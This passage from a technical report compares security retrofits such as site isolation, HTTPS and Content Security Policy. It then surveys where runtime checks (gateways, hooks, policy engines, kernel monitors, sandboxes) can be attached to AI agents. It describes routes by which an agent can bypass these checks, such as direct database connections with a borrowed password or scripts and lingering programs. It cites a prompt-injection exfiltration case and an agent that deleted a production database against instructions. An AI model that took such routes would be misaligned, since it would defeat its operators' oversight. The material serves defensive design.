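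The dental-software firm could put a proxy in front of its billing database to refuse any refund above $200. The operations agent's normal tool calls would go through the proxy, but the agent could still connect to the database directly, using its shell and the engineer's password. It might do this without hostile intent, just to finish a ticket after the proxy refused a refund. The agent could bypass a gateway designed for agents in the same way.

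To close it, the firm should give the proxy its own database account, with a password the agent cannot read. It should then change the engineer's password, remove any copies the agent can access, and set the database to reject direct connections from the agent's machine. Adding a restricted account while the old password still works would be like installing ARCADE without revoking the cardiologists' broad permission.

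Before blocking any route, the firm should check the connection log for other programs that use the database. The overnight program that pays refunds may connect with the same password, and if the firm overlooked it, clinics would stop receiving refunds. That program can keep a direct connection through its own account, with a named owner and an expiry date that the database enforces.

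## Which retrofits succeeded, and what did they have in common?

Microsoft nearly ended the use of an old login method, while Intel's MPX was soon abandoned. Most of the other retrofits ended somewhere in between. Counting users is not enough to rank them, because a protection can be widely adopted and do little good. A stricter test requires that the protection is on by default, that most of the people or systems it was designed for use it, and that somebody has measured a fall in the harm it was supposed to prevent. The last requirement is the hardest to meet, because companies can count installations but can rarely tell how many attacks a protection prevented.

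Three changes to the web are useful to compare because they reached many of the same browsers over the same decade but turned out very differently.

### A separate process for each website

Browsers run code from websites that may be hostile. Chrome has long run that code in renderers, separate processes with few permissions, so that a malicious page cannot easily install software on the computer. But pages from different sites often shared a renderer. If a malicious page contained a frame showing the user's bank, the attacker's code and the bank's page could be in the same memory, separated only by the renderer's own checks. An attacker could bypass those checks by exploiting a flaw in the renderer.

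*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Google gave each site its own renderer in Chrome. The browser's main process records which site each renderer belongs to. If a malicious page's renderer requests a bank's cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in, the main process refuses and can shut that renderer down. The check runs outside the renderer it restrains, as Anderson wanted for a reference monitor.

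The work on Chrome took five years. About 350 people made roughly 4,000 commits (recorded changes to the code), which added or altered some 450,000 lines in 9,000 files. Developers had written much of Chrome on the assumption that a whole page was in one process. To search a page for a word, for example, the main process now has to collect results from several renderer processes without revealing to one site whether the word appears in another site's frame.

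The median user's renderer count rose from 4.4 to 6.2, but each renderer was smaller, so total memory use rose by only 9 to 13 percent. Pages took at most 2.25 percent longer to first show content. The overhead had looked much higher in laboratory tests. One page that needed ten renderers used 89 percent more memory when it was the only page open, but real users have several tabs open, and pages from the same site can share a renderer.

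Google first isolated the pages of Chrome extensions, which affected about 1 percent of page loads. It then let companies choose valuable sites to isolate, which produced at least 24 early bug reports. Finally, it turned on full isolation for a growing share of users, reaching everyone on desktops and laptops by mid-2018. Because phones have less memory, Chrome for Android later isolated only selected sites.

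Site isolation also benefited from luck. Google had begun the project because of flaws in the renderer. Then researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, attacks that exploit the processor and can let a web page read other data in its process even if the browser has no bugs. The browser's other defences against these attacks slowed some programs by up to 15 percent and could not stop every variant. Chrome removed those defences once site isolation was on, which offset some of the retrofit's overhead.

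In the six months before Chrome launched site isolation, Google received nine reports of flaws that let one site read another's data. It received two in the next six months, and site isolation blocked both on desktops. If the launch had made no difference, a split at least that favourable would occur about one time in 30. The numbers are small, though, and some researchers turned to data that Chrome does not isolate. Reis and colleagues count 14 flaws that exposed images or media from other sites.

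### HTTPS

When a browser loads a page over plain HTTP, anyone who controls part of the connection, such as the owner of a café's wireless network, can read the page or replace it. HTTPS encrypts the connection and uses a certificate to confirm which site is at the other end.

*10 Years of Web Security* (Helme, 2026) reports that in a crawl of the million most popular sites, 658,038 of the 819,002 that responded, or 80.3 percent, used HTTPS. In 2015, 62,043 did. *Security*, a chapter of HTTP Archive's Web Almanac, gives a higher figure of 97.3 percent for mobile home pages. Google's *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the HTTPS share of Chrome's page loads rose from 30–45 percent in 2015 to 95–99 percent around 2020, then levelled off.

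Differences in method probably explain much of the gap. *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026* (Helme, 2026) reports that its crawler requests each site over HTTP and counts it only if the site redirects to HTTPS. The 80.3 percent therefore excludes sites that offer HTTPS without requiring it. Google counts page loads, so popular sites count for more in its figure.

Browser makers used what HTTP Archive calls a carrot and a stick, restricting powerful new features to secure pages and showing more and more warnings on the rest. Switching to secure pages also became easier. Certificates for public sites are now free, and Let's Encrypt, which issues them for 52.6 percent of sites, automates renewal.

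Chrome dealt with the remainder in stages. In 2022, it added an optional setting that warns users before opening a page without HTTPS. A 2025 trial showed that the median user would see less than one warning a week, partly because Chrome does not repeat the warning for sites a person visits regularly. Google had also exempted private addresses, such as a home router's, because their owners cannot easily get certificates. It planned to switch the setting on in April 2026 for more than a billion users who had chosen extra protection. By October, the warning was on by default for everyone, according to *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026).

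These figures measure exposure rather than the number of attacks. The share of page loads that an eavesdropper could read or alter fell from more than half to about 5 percent or less.

### Content Security Policy

Suppose a dental clinic's website lets patients post reviews, and an attacker posts one that contains a script. If the site fails to remove the script, every visitor's browser runs it as though the clinic had written it, and the script can act in the account of any patient who is logged in. Content Security Policy (CSP), which browsers have widely supported since 2012, is a second line of defence. The site sends the browser a list of approved sources for scripts, and the browser refuses to run scripts from anywhere else.

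The script in the review is an inline script, one written directly into the page, so a useful policy has to ban inline scripts. But many sites depend on them. A setting called "unsafe-inline" keeps those sites working by allowing all inline scripts, including the attacker's. A safer way is to use a nonce, a random value that the server puts in the policy and on each script it approves. The attacker can't predict the nonce, so the browser ignores the script in the review.

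*CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (2016) examined 26,011 distinct policies from about 1.7 million hosts and found ways around 94.72 percent of them. Lists of approved domains were a large part of the problem, since 14 of the 15 domains that sites most often approved hosted something an attacker could use to run their own code. Because many hosts used the same weak policies, 99.34 percent of hosts with CSP got no protection against injected scripts.

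Ten years later, Helme's crawl found CSP on 170,057 sites, about 21 percent of those that responded, which is close to HTTP Archive's 21.9 percent. But Helme found "unsafe-inline" in 46.8 percent of policies and HTTP Archive found it in 92 percent, apparently because HTTP Archive counts only policies with rules for scripts. Many sites use CSP just to enforce HTTPS or to stop other sites from displaying their pages in a frame. Those policies don't block injected scripts either, so the 46.8 percent figure makes CSP look stronger than it is.

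The 92 percent figure overstates the problem, because browsers ignore "unsafe-inline" if the policy also contains a nonce. About 20 percent of policies with script rules contain one. Even if all of those are sound, roughly 70 percent of policies with script rules still let almost any inline script run.

*Complex Security Policy?* (Roth, Barron and colleagues), a study of archived copies of 10,000 popular sites from 2012 to 2018, shows why so many site owners settle for this. Airbnb started in log-only mode in November 2014 with a list of 17 approved sites. When it began enforcing a policy the following May, it allowed scripts from any HTTPS address. It then changed the policy 222 times by December 2017, just to keep up with its own inline scripts, and did not enforce a lasting list of approved sites until March 2018. Lists also decay. Of 373 sites that approved particular domains, 50 had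 at least one entry that an attacker might have been able to exploit, such as an expired domain or a typing error.

### The results side by side

| Retrofit | On by default | Widely used | Measured fall in harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rust for new Android code | Yes | Yes | Memory-safety errors fell from 76% to under 20% of vulnerabilities | Success |
| Hardened C++ library at Google | Yes | Yes | Segmentation faults fell 30% | Success |
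| Site isolation in Chrome | Yes, on desktop | Yes, on desktop | Reports of cross-site flaws fell from 9 to 2 in six months | Success on desktop |
| End of basic authentication in Exchange Online | Yes | Yes, except SMTP AUTH | 67% fewer compromised accounts among customers that had disabled it | Success, with one part unfinished |
| SELinux on Android | Yes | Yes | Stopped or contained most test exploits and protected phones from one known flaw | Success, on thinner evidence |
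| HTTPS | Yes, in Chrome since 2026 | Yes | Only exposure measured | Probable success |
| BeyondCorp | Yes, for Google's staff | Yes, with long-lived exceptions | Not measured | Unproven |
| SELinux on Fedora | Yes | Mostly | Not measured | Unproven |
| CHERI | No | No | Tests only | Too early to judge |
| Content Security Policy | No | About a fifth of sites | None shown, and most script rules are weak | Failure so far |
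| MPX | No | No | None | Failure |

"Unproven" is not a polite word for failure. BeyondCorp may have prevented serious break-ins.

### Overhead and compatibility

A 2013 academic survey of memory protections proposed criteria for predicting which ones would be widely adopted. It found that protections that slow programs by more than about 10 percent rarely become common, and some people in the industry put the limit at 5 percent. For example, most Linux distributions at the time loaded libraries at random addresses, which makes attacks harder, but didn't do this for main programs because it would have slowed them by about 10 percent on 32-bit machines. The survey treated extra memory use as a smaller problem.

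Their other main requirement was compatibility. Developers should be able to add a protection to one library at a time, without editing the programs it protects, and it should work alongside libraries that lack it. It should also cause no false alarms, because an unnecessary crash is unacceptable in a live system.

These criteria were meant for memory protections, and they work well for them. MPX was slow and broke many programs, while Google's library checks added very little overhead and required only a rebuild. The criteria are harder to apply to the other cases.

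CSP is an exception to the rule about overhead. It is one of the two failures, even though comparing a script's source with a short list takes a browser almost no time, so low overhead is not enough for a retrofit to succeed. SELinux may be an exception in the other direction. Fedora switched it on by default even though, in early tests, SELinux with its policy loaded cut a web server's capacity by 16 to 21 percent. But later versions may have been faster, and most programs use the network less heavily than a web server does. Site isolation's memory overhead of 9 to 13 percent would also exceed the limit if the limit applied to memory. Chrome's developers accepted it because of Spectre, which suggests that people tolerate more overhead when the threat is serious.

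Compatibility explains CSP better, because a strict policy forces site owners to rewrite pages. But HTTPS and Microsoft's shutdown both went ahead, even though HTTPS also required work from site owners and the shutdown broke email programs that customers relied on. Compatibility fits more of the cases if it accounts for who has to do the work. Google's engineers changed 450,000 lines of Chrome so that site owners would have to change almost nothing. After the launch, they received around 20 bug reports about the new design, none serious enough to make them switch it off.

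Google sometimes gave up protection to achieve this. Pages often load scripts and images from other sites, so Chrome has to let those files into the renderer while keeping private documents out. Servers label many files wrongly, and blocking by label alone would have stopped 20 percent of responses. Chrome therefore also checks the beginning of a file and lets it through unless the content matches the label, which reduces the share blocked to less than 1 percent. MPX made a similar concession and lost much of its value, but in Chrome it affects only one layer of the protection, and a site's owner can close the gap for a sensitive file by sending an extra instruction with it.

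### Defaults, rules and early benefits

In all the clear successes, one organisation could change the default for everyone. Google controls Chrome and Android, and Microsoft runs Exchange Online. Helme finds the same pattern across the web. Protections that a hosting or network company can switch on for its customers have spread steadily, while those that each site must configure have lagged. The number of sites using a feature that lets browsers report connection errors rose from about 12,000 in 2020 to 289,021. Around 97 percent of those sites send the reports to Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites and had switched the feature on for them. Helme founded Report URI, which sells tools for monitoring CSP, and so has a commercial interest in arguing that site owners need help, but the counts come from public data.

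Control over one part of a system may not be enough for a retrofit to succeed. Intel could put MPX in every chip it made, but it could not make developers compile their programs to use it.

The successful retrofits also required users to write few rules or none. Site isolation applies one rule to every website, and the C++ library checks every position against a length. By contrast, a site that adopts CSP has to identify every script its pages use and keep the list current. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is SELinux, which both Fedora and Android used. Administrators often had to adapt Fedora's long policy, while Android's was short and app developers wrote none of it.

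These two factors are connected, because a company can switch on a protection for all its users only if one set of rules suits nearly all of them. A website builder can add a CSP to all its customers' sites because it wrote the pages, and HTTP Archive found one on 96 percent of sites made with GoDaddy's builder. A browser maker could not impose one on the whole web without breaking many pages.

When nobody can impose a retrofit, it helps if adopters benefit early. A site that moved to HTTPS protected its own visitors immediately and gained access to new browser features, whatever other sites did. With CSP, by contrast, a site's owner does most of the work before the policy is strict enough to stop anything. CHERI faces a similar difficulty, with its chip and software suppliers in deadlock.

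Staged rollout was common among the successful retrofits, but some failed ones used it too. Of the 449 sites that Roth and colleagues found testing script rules in log-only mode, only 130, or 29 percent, went on to enforce such rules. The email standard DMARC lets the owner of a domain tell mail services what to do with messages that forge its name. In Helme's crawl, 51.4 percent of the sites with a DMARC record only monitor such messages. Somebody still has to fix the problems that the logs reveal and switch on blocking. Google announced the month when Chrome's HTTPS warnings would start a year in advance and kept to it.

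The dental-software firm owns the scaffold, so it can also set a default for all its agents. Its rules are the weak point, because only some of them can be shared. A refund limit can be the same for every agent, but the list of permitted tables differs between agents and changes with the work, much like Airbnb's list of scripts. The firm should therefore begin with the shared limits and, before it starts logging, set a date for blocking to begin.

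### What the comparison cannot settle

The clear successes had low overhead, one organisation in charge and few rules for users to write, and most also had a staged rollout. Eleven cases are too few to show how much each factor contributes, especially as the factors occur together. Even the SELinux comparison between Android and Fedora is imperfect, because they differed in more than policy length, and Google could also require phone makers to keep SELinux on.

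The selection also favours retrofits that succeeded, because companies publish papers about those and have little reason to explain what went wrong with the ones they abandoned. MPX is an exception because outside researchers tested it thoroughly and the code's removal from Linux was public. Many of the favourable figures come from the organisations that did the work. Large technology companies also have more engineers and more control over their software than most firms do.

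The verdicts also depend on when they are made. In 2015, less than 7 percent of the sites in Helme's crawl redirected visitors to HTTPS, and a table drawn up then would have listed HTTPS among the failures. CHERI's verdict could improve in the same way if its chips reach enough customers.

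## Where can a check be attached to a running agent, and which actions does it see?

The quickest way to restrict an agent is to add an instruction such as "never refund more than $200", but this isn't a check, because the model can fail to follow it. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this approach "Pretty Please policy enforcement" and blames it for an accident in which a coding agent deleted a production database after its user told it to change nothing.

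A real check runs in ordinary software, after the model requests an action and before the action takes effect. Operators can put one in a gateway in front of the agent's tools, in a hook that the scaffold calls before each tool call, in a policy engine inside the scaffold, or in the operating system underneath. None of these positions alone provides complete mediation, in which every action is checked, because a check covers only the actions that pass through it.

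### A gateway in front of the tools

Many agents get their tools from tool servers, separate programs that each offer a few functions, such as looking up a payment. Scaffolds often communicate with these servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard format for tool requests. A gateway is a proxy for this traffic, much like the one Google put in front of its internal applications. To add one, the operator changes the tool server's address in the scaffold's settings, without changing the model or the agent's code. Requests then go to the gateway, which forwards the ones its rules allow.

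A gateway receives the whole request, so it can read the function's name and every argument. For example, it could compare a refund amount with a limit. It does not receive the customer's ticket or the agent's earlier steps unless the scaffold sends them. One gateway can serve many agents, even if they use different scaffolds.

Actions that don't involve a request to a tool server never reach the gateway. These include shell commands, changes to local files, and network connections that a program opens itself. Some tool calls also bypass the gateway, because scaffolds often start tool servers on their own machine and exchange messages with them directly.

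### A hook before each tool call

Most popular scaffolds already have a hook in the right place for a check, which the early Linux kernel did not. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) lists hooks that run before a tool call or shell command in OpenClaw, Cursor, Claude Code, LangChain and CrewAI, all widely used agents or toolkits for building them. Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks* suggests using hooks to block dangerous operations, keep an audit log or require a person's approval.

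Anthropic gives an example for Claude Code, its coding agent:

1. The model requests a shell command that deletes a folder and everything in it.
2. Before running the command, the scaffold looks for a hook that applies to deletions and finds one.
3. It passes the request to a short script that the operator wrote.
4. The script finds the forbidden command in the text and returns "deny".
5. The scaffold does not run the command, and the agent continues with its task.

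Here the operator only has to write the script and add a setting. AgentGuard, a research system from Fudan University, also works with agents that developers built themselves. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) say in *AgentGuard* that connecting it takes about ten lines of code. Those lines send each tool call to a central server, which allows it, denies it or holds it for a person to review. The server can apply fixed rules or use a language model to judge the call. The rules can also refer to earlier calls in the same session, so an operator could forbid an agent from sending email after it has read a confidential file.

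A hook has more context than a gateway because the scaffold holds the conversation as well as the request. For example, a hook could compare a refund with the complaint that led to it. A hook also adds little delay. Uchibeke measured a median of 53 milliseconds per decision, which adds less than 3 percent to a step in which the model takes two seconds to respond.

Uchibeke also tested such a check in a contest with a $5,000 prize. Under a permissive policy, attackers persuaded the model to take a forbidden action in 74.6 percent of attempts. Under a restrictive policy, a similar group of attackers failed in all 879 attempts. Uchibeke's company develops the check, and a restrictive policy also leaves attackers fewer targets. Still, the result shows why a check outside the model is useful: it can block a forbidden action even when someone has fooled the model.

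The hook's main weakness is that it runs only once, before the tool starts. If the agent runs a script, the hook receives the command that starts it, but the script's own actions do not pass through the scaffold. *Agent-Warden* (2026) points out that logs kept at this level can also miss the actions of compiled programs and of any programs they start.

A hook also runs only where the scaffold's developers have added a call to it. *Codex CLI Hooks Graduate to Stable* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a gap in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Its hook ran before shell commands but not before edits made with the agent's built-in editing tool. A user reported the problem in April 2026, and the developers fixed it within two days, then extended the hook to MCP tool calls. Some similar gaps in Linux lasted for years. An operator should therefore test a hook against every tool the agent has, and repeat the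 test after each update.

Hooks can themselves create a risk because they are programs that start automatically. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude Code used to read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the project, so a stranger's project could include a hook that ran without consent. Claude Code now reads those settings only after the user agrees. OpenAI likewise requires users to review most hooks before Codex will run them.

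### A policy engine inside the scaffold

Operators can also load the decision engine into the scaffold's process, which avoids calling a script or a server for each request. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) describes a free set of packages that can do this. The toolkit connects to the extension points of common frameworks, so developers can add it with a few lines of configuration. Its engine takes under 0.1 milliseconds to decide in at least 99 percent of cases, and it accepts rules written for Cedar, the engine that ARCADE connected to databases.

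Because each framework has its own kind of hook, a company that uses several would normally have to write the same rule several times. In response, Microsoft published the Agent Control Specification, which defines eight points where any agent's scaffold can consult a policy:

- when the agent starts and when it shuts down;
- when it receives the user's input and when it gives its final answer;
- before and after each call to the model;
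- before and after each tool call.

Before a tool call, the engine receives the tool's name, its arguments and a snapshot of the session, which can include earlier calls and approvals. In Microsoft's example, an email agent may write only to colleagues. A single rule file produces the same refusal in Python and JavaScript programs.

An engine inside the scaffold gets the same tool calls as a hook and misses the same actions. It is faster, but it shares a process with the software it is meant to restrain. Anderson's first requirement was that a check be tamper-proof, but any code that can alter the scaffold can also alter an engine inside it. AgentGuard at least keeps its rules on a separate server, although the code that queries the server is still in the scaffold.

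Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes three limits of the toolkit. The toolkit judges actions one at a time, so if the rules allow an agent to read a customer list and to post messages, the agent can post the list. Its log records what the agent attempted and whether the policy allowed it, but not whether the action succeeded. It also doesn't track the passwords and access tokens an agent has collected from earlier tasks.

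If a developer installs the engine but forgets to load a policy, the engine by default allows every action, and the dashboard still shows the agent as "governed". A hurried operator is more likely to run into this limitation than any other. Microsoft recommends a strict mode for production, in which the engine refuses any action the rules do not explicitly allow.

### The kernel and the sandbox

Programs have to go through the kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. A check in the kernel can therefore cover scripts and background programs that a hook in the scaffold misses. Linux's eBPF feature lets an administrator load small, verified programs into the kernel without restarting the machine. ActPlane, a research system, uses eBPF to attach rules to some of the security hooks that Linux developers added for SELinux and its rivals. The agent's code does not change,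 but the operator needs administrator rights on the agent's machine.

ActPlane applies its rules to the agent and to every program the agent starts. It also tracks earlier events by labeling programs and files. A program that reads a file of passwords gets a label, and the label spreads to the files that program writes and the programs it starts. A rule can stop any program with that label from connecting to the internet. Another rule can stop a coding agent from committing its changes unless the tests have passed since its last edit.

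Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared ActPlane with three checks that work on tool calls, using 190 recordings of a coding agent, 114 of which broke a rule. Some of these violations were made directly through a tool call, while in others the forbidden step happened inside a script or another file. ActPlane led to the right outcome in 75.8 percent of recordings, and the tool-call checks in 45 to 49 percent. ActPlane and the tool-call checks performed about equally well on direct violations, so nearly all of ActPlane's advantage came from the indirect ones. ActPlane slowed an agent's work by 1.9 percent and a much heavier test by up to 8.4 percent.

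When ActPlane's refusal message included the rule the agent had broken and how to comply, the agent complied after 97.7 percent of detections, compared with 31.4 percent when the message was a bare error. But ActPlane also interfered in 18 of the 76 recordings in which the agent had done nothing wrong, nearly always because a rule was too broad.

In a second test, an agent was given 361 office and personal tasks designed to elicit unsafe actions. Without protection, it did something unsafe in 106 of them, and ActPlane prevented 78 of these. The unsafe actions that ActPlane missed included changes to a database inside another service, and a wrong refund would be this kind of change.

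A sandbox also works at this level, but it sets fixed limits on what the agent can reach instead of judging each action. Claude Code originally asked its user to approve most actions, and users approved about 93 percent of the requests. Anthropic then added a sandbox that lets the agent write only in its own workspace and blocks the network by default. Because the agent could work freely inside those limits, permission requests fell by 84 percent. According to Sophos, most scaffolds now come with some kind of sandbox, but operators often have to switch it on.

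Stronger isolation can create blind spots. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel. Anthropic had to leave local tool servers outside the virtual machine, partly because some of them need to reach databases and other programs on the real computer. Customers also found that their security software could not monitor what happened inside it. Anthropic now lets them export logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

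### Counting the actions that reach a check

Developers of these tools tend to test them on the actions they were built to catch. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, instead asked how many of an agent's possible actions reach each kind of check at all. They identified 15 paths from a model's decision to an effect:

- two inside the scaffold, which can run a function in memory or work with files and network connections itself;
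- two through other programs, which may finish with the tool call or keep running after it;
- two over the network, either directly or through a helper program on the same machine;
- four through tool servers, which may be remote, local (in two variants) or called from inside another tool;
- one through a second agent;
- one through a scheduler or similar service that runs the task later;
- one where the scaffold acts on the model's text without a tool call;
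- two through other messages in the tool protocol, including requests that a tool server sends back to the scaffold.

They then worked out which paths a check would cover in eight arrangements taken from real products. Some results depend on how the operator configures the system. For example, the configuration can determine whether a second agent inherits the first one's checks.

| Arrangement | Paths checked | Paths blocked | Depends on setup |
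|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gateway for remote tool servers | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| The same gateway, with direct network access blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| The same again, with local tool servers routed through the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Scaffold's own permission system | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Permission system plus a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Policy engine in the scaffold | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 |

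Only a check in the kernel covers all five of these paths: the scaffold's own file and network operations, local helper programs, scheduled tasks, programs that keep running after the tool call ends, and requests from a tool server back to the scaffold. Using a gateway together with the scaffold's permission system still misses all five. Most of the products that Toyoda and colleagues classified use one of the narrower arrangements, most often a gateway.

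A test of these predictions replayed a fixed set of actions through real scaffolds, with no model involved, so every run was identical. The set's 15 actions covered only four of the 15 paths. Seven were tool calls, and the other eight wrote files, started programs, opened network connections or accessed credentials. A separate monitoring tool recorded what happened in the kernel. Any action that appeared in that record but not in the check's log had bypassed the check.

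The gateway runs mainly used the enforcement module from Microsoft's toolkit, which can also work as a gateway. As predicted, a plain gateway checked only the calls to remote tool servers. The checks in the scaffold covered all seven tool calls and missed the other eight actions.

For the kernel, the researchers used ActPlane, which did much worse than the table suggests. It allowed six actions, stopped one and missed eight. It missed all seven tool calls and a type of network message for which it has no hook. The 13 paths are therefore an upper limit for a check in the kernel, and an actual product covers only the operations its developers have attached it to. ActPlane also failed to load on two of the three kernel versions they tried, so an operator may have to change the machine's kernel before using it.

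These results suggest putting checks in both positions. The checks in the scaffold covered the seven tool calls, and ActPlane covered seven of the eight other actions, so together they should cover 14 of the 15. Nobody has tested that combination, but Toyoda and colleagues also recommend checks at different levels.

The study measures only coverage, so an action counts as checked even if a badly written rule then allows it. The predictions for the other 11 paths come from analysis alone, including the claim that four of the five hard-to-reach paths escape every check below the kernel.

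### More actions, less meaning

A check in the kernel covers a lot, but checks elsewhere are still useful. The kernel can detect a connection to the billing machine but not its purpose, just as it could not recognise a paste in the X server. Its record looks the same for a refund of $20, a refund of $20,000 and a harmless lookup. The record also doesn't identify the tool or the session, and it is mixed with records of other programs on the machine.

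| Position | What the operator changes | What the check can read |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Tool server addresses | Function name and arguments |
| Hook in the scaffold | A setting and a script, or about ten lines of code | Function name, arguments and session |
| Policy engine in the scaffold | A package and a few lines of configuration | The same, if the scaffold supplies it |
| Kernel | Software on the agent's machine, with administrator rights | Programs, files and network addresses |

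Zheng and colleagues give some idea of how many rules a check in the kernel can enforce. They collected 1,361 rules from the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give their coding agents. ActPlane, a check of this kind, can enforce 45 percent of them. Another 38 percent concern the contents of files, and 17 percent concern things like tone or reasoning, which leave no trace in the kernel. ActPlane couldn't enforce a limit on refunds either, because that depends on a number inside a message.

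Even a rule suited to kernel enforcement often has to be made more specific first. For example, "Run the tests before committing" does not name the command that runs the tests. ActPlane lets the agent fill in such details, since the agent has already read the project's files. The agent can add restrictions but cannot weaken rules that its operator loaded first.

*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Argus, which records what the user asked for and compares the agent's activity in the kernel with that request. It stops only the offending program and tells the agent why, so that the rest of the task can continue. In its developers' tests, Argus blocked most but by no means all attacks. Guessing a user's intention from file and network activity will probably remain error-prone.

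### What each check would cover at the dental-software firm

Suppose the firm has moved its refund function to a tool server on another machine and kept the ticket tool as a small program next to the scaffold. The agent still has its shell. The last column assumes a kernel tool with a hook for each kind of action, but ActPlane's results show that an operator shouldn't rely on that assumption.

| What the agent does | Gateway | Hook or engine in the scaffold | Kernel |
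|---|---|---|---|
| Issues a refund through the billing tool | Reads the amount | Reads the amount and the ticket | Records a connection |
| Closes a ticket through the local tool | Misses it | Reads the request | Records a program and its connections |
| Runs a script that connects to the billing database | Misses it | Reads only the command that starts the script | Records a connection |
| Leaves a program running after the tool call | Misses it | Reads only the command that starts the program | Records files and connections |

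Only the checks in the first two columns can enforce a $200 limit, and they can't enforce it on the script. Closing the script's direct route to the database would help more than writing more elaborate rules about suspicious shell commands.

### Closing the other routes

The firm can first send the ticket tool's requests through the gateway as well, then set its network to block every connection from the agent's machine except those to the gateway and the model provider. The script in the third row would then fail to reach the database, even without a rule to detect its purpose. In the guardscope tests, such a block stopped both direct connections, and the kernel records confirmed this. Neither step changes the agent's model or instructions. The network block should still start in log-only mode.

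An agent can still misuse the connections that a network filter leaves open. Cowork's filter, for instance, had to let the agent contact Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent upload a user's documents to somebody else's account on that service. The filter allowed the transfer because it checked only the destination. Anthropic concluded that approving an address means approving everything an agent can do there, and it now also checks that each request carries the credentials of the user's own session.

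Finding all the routes is harder than blocking them. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) notes that an agent may be able to produce the same effect by clicking on a screen, typing a command, running a script or calling a tool. The paper's demonstration system had 12 kinds of effect and 60 routes to them. It recommends that operators list every route and not treat approval for one as approval for another, because the second may use different default settings. For refunds, the firm's list might include the billing tool, the database itself and the web page that its human staff use.

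The firm can also put a check in the refund function itself. Faramesh, a commercial system, signs each action it approves, and the tool refuses any request without a valid signature. The refund function would then refuse unsigned requests even if they came by a route the firm had forgotten to check. In *Faramesh*, Fatmi (2026) reports that all 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly failed in a test, and that a typical decision took about two milliseconds. Fatmi's company makes the system, and the test ran on one computer with tools adapted for the purpose. The firm could adapt its own refund function, but not software it buys from others.

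These measures protect the billing database but not the scaffold's hook. Keeping the agent's shell from altering the hook requires a sandbox or a check in the kernel. The firm should also test its check, as guardscope's developers did by starting each run with a request that the check had to block. If the dental firm sends a $201 test refund after every update and one goes through, its engineer will know the check has stopped working.

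## How do you take permissions away from an agent that already has them?

A check on the refund tool limits one function, but the dental-software firm's operations agent still logs in with the engineer's account, which can delete whole tables from the billing database. To reduce those permissions, the firm has to find its agents, give each one its own account, record what they do, draft rules, test them in log-only mode and then enforce them. The order matters partly because restricting the shared account first would also lock the engineer out of work she needs to do.

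### Finding the agents

Companies often don't know which agents they have. Brockway (2026), in *Inheriting the Receipts*, recommends listing the AI tools in use, the accounts behind them and the data that leaves the company through them. Purchase records show the assistants the company bought, but not a plug-in an engineer installed or an AI feature a supplier switched on in an existing product. The dental firm could start with its bills from model providers and its database connection logs, since an agent has to call a model and log in somewhere.

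Tool servers belong on the list too. According to *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026), a team can set one up in an afternoon, and a large company can have dozens within months. Some teams required no login because they considered their server internal, and others gave every caller the same key. The servers kept incompatible logs, so it was hard to find out who had used which tool. When an employee left, the company had to ask each server's team to remove that person's access.

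### Giving each agent its own account

Brockway argues that companies should manage agents' accounts much as they manage employees' accounts, and close them when the work ends. Every tool call should also carry the identity of the person or agent that delegated the task. The billing database's log would then show that the operations agent made the refund, and on whose authority.

The new account can start with all the permissions the engineer has. This doesn't make the agent safer, but it should cause little disruption, and it lets the firm tell the agent's requests from the engineer's. The firm can then make the agent's credentials expire sooner. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends that a separate service issue a short-lived credential for each operation. If a credential works for only two minutes, a copy left in a log file soon becomes useless.

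### Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

An agent can use its own account only if its tools can identify it. The Model Context Protocol did not require authentication (proof of who is calling) when Anthropic released it in November 2024. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the protocol's original use, which was connecting programs on a single machine. Developers then began to put tool servers on the internet, so the protocol needed a retrofit to add authentication.

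| Revision | Change to authorization |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Adds a framework based on OAuth 2.1, in which a program uses a limited token instead of the user's password |
| June 2025 | Requires a server to check that a token was meant for it |
| November 2025 | Prefers a new way for agent software to identify itself, and lets it request permissions as it needs them |
| July 2026 | Ties a program's credentials to the service that issued them, and marks the older way of registering programs for removal |

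The protocol's change lists, from Model Context Protocol (2025) to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), record the first and last of these steps. The November 2025 change is especially useful for reducing permissions because it lets an agent start with permission to read payments and request permission to refund one only when a ticket requires it.

Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 working servers on the internet. About 41 percent still let anyone use their tools without authentication, 29 percent relied on a fixed key or token, and 30 percent used OAuth. Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records from a company's internal system. All 119 OAuth servers that they could test fully had at least one security flaw, though these were a small and unusual subset of the 2,428 that used OAuth.

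In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 servers in July 2026 and found that 91.8 percent did not use OAuth. That figure includes servers protected by a fixed key, so the comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is about 70 percent. Padilla also found 687 tools that offered shell access without any access control. About 42 percent of the servers in one scan had disappeared three days later, so a list of tool servers can go out of date within a week.

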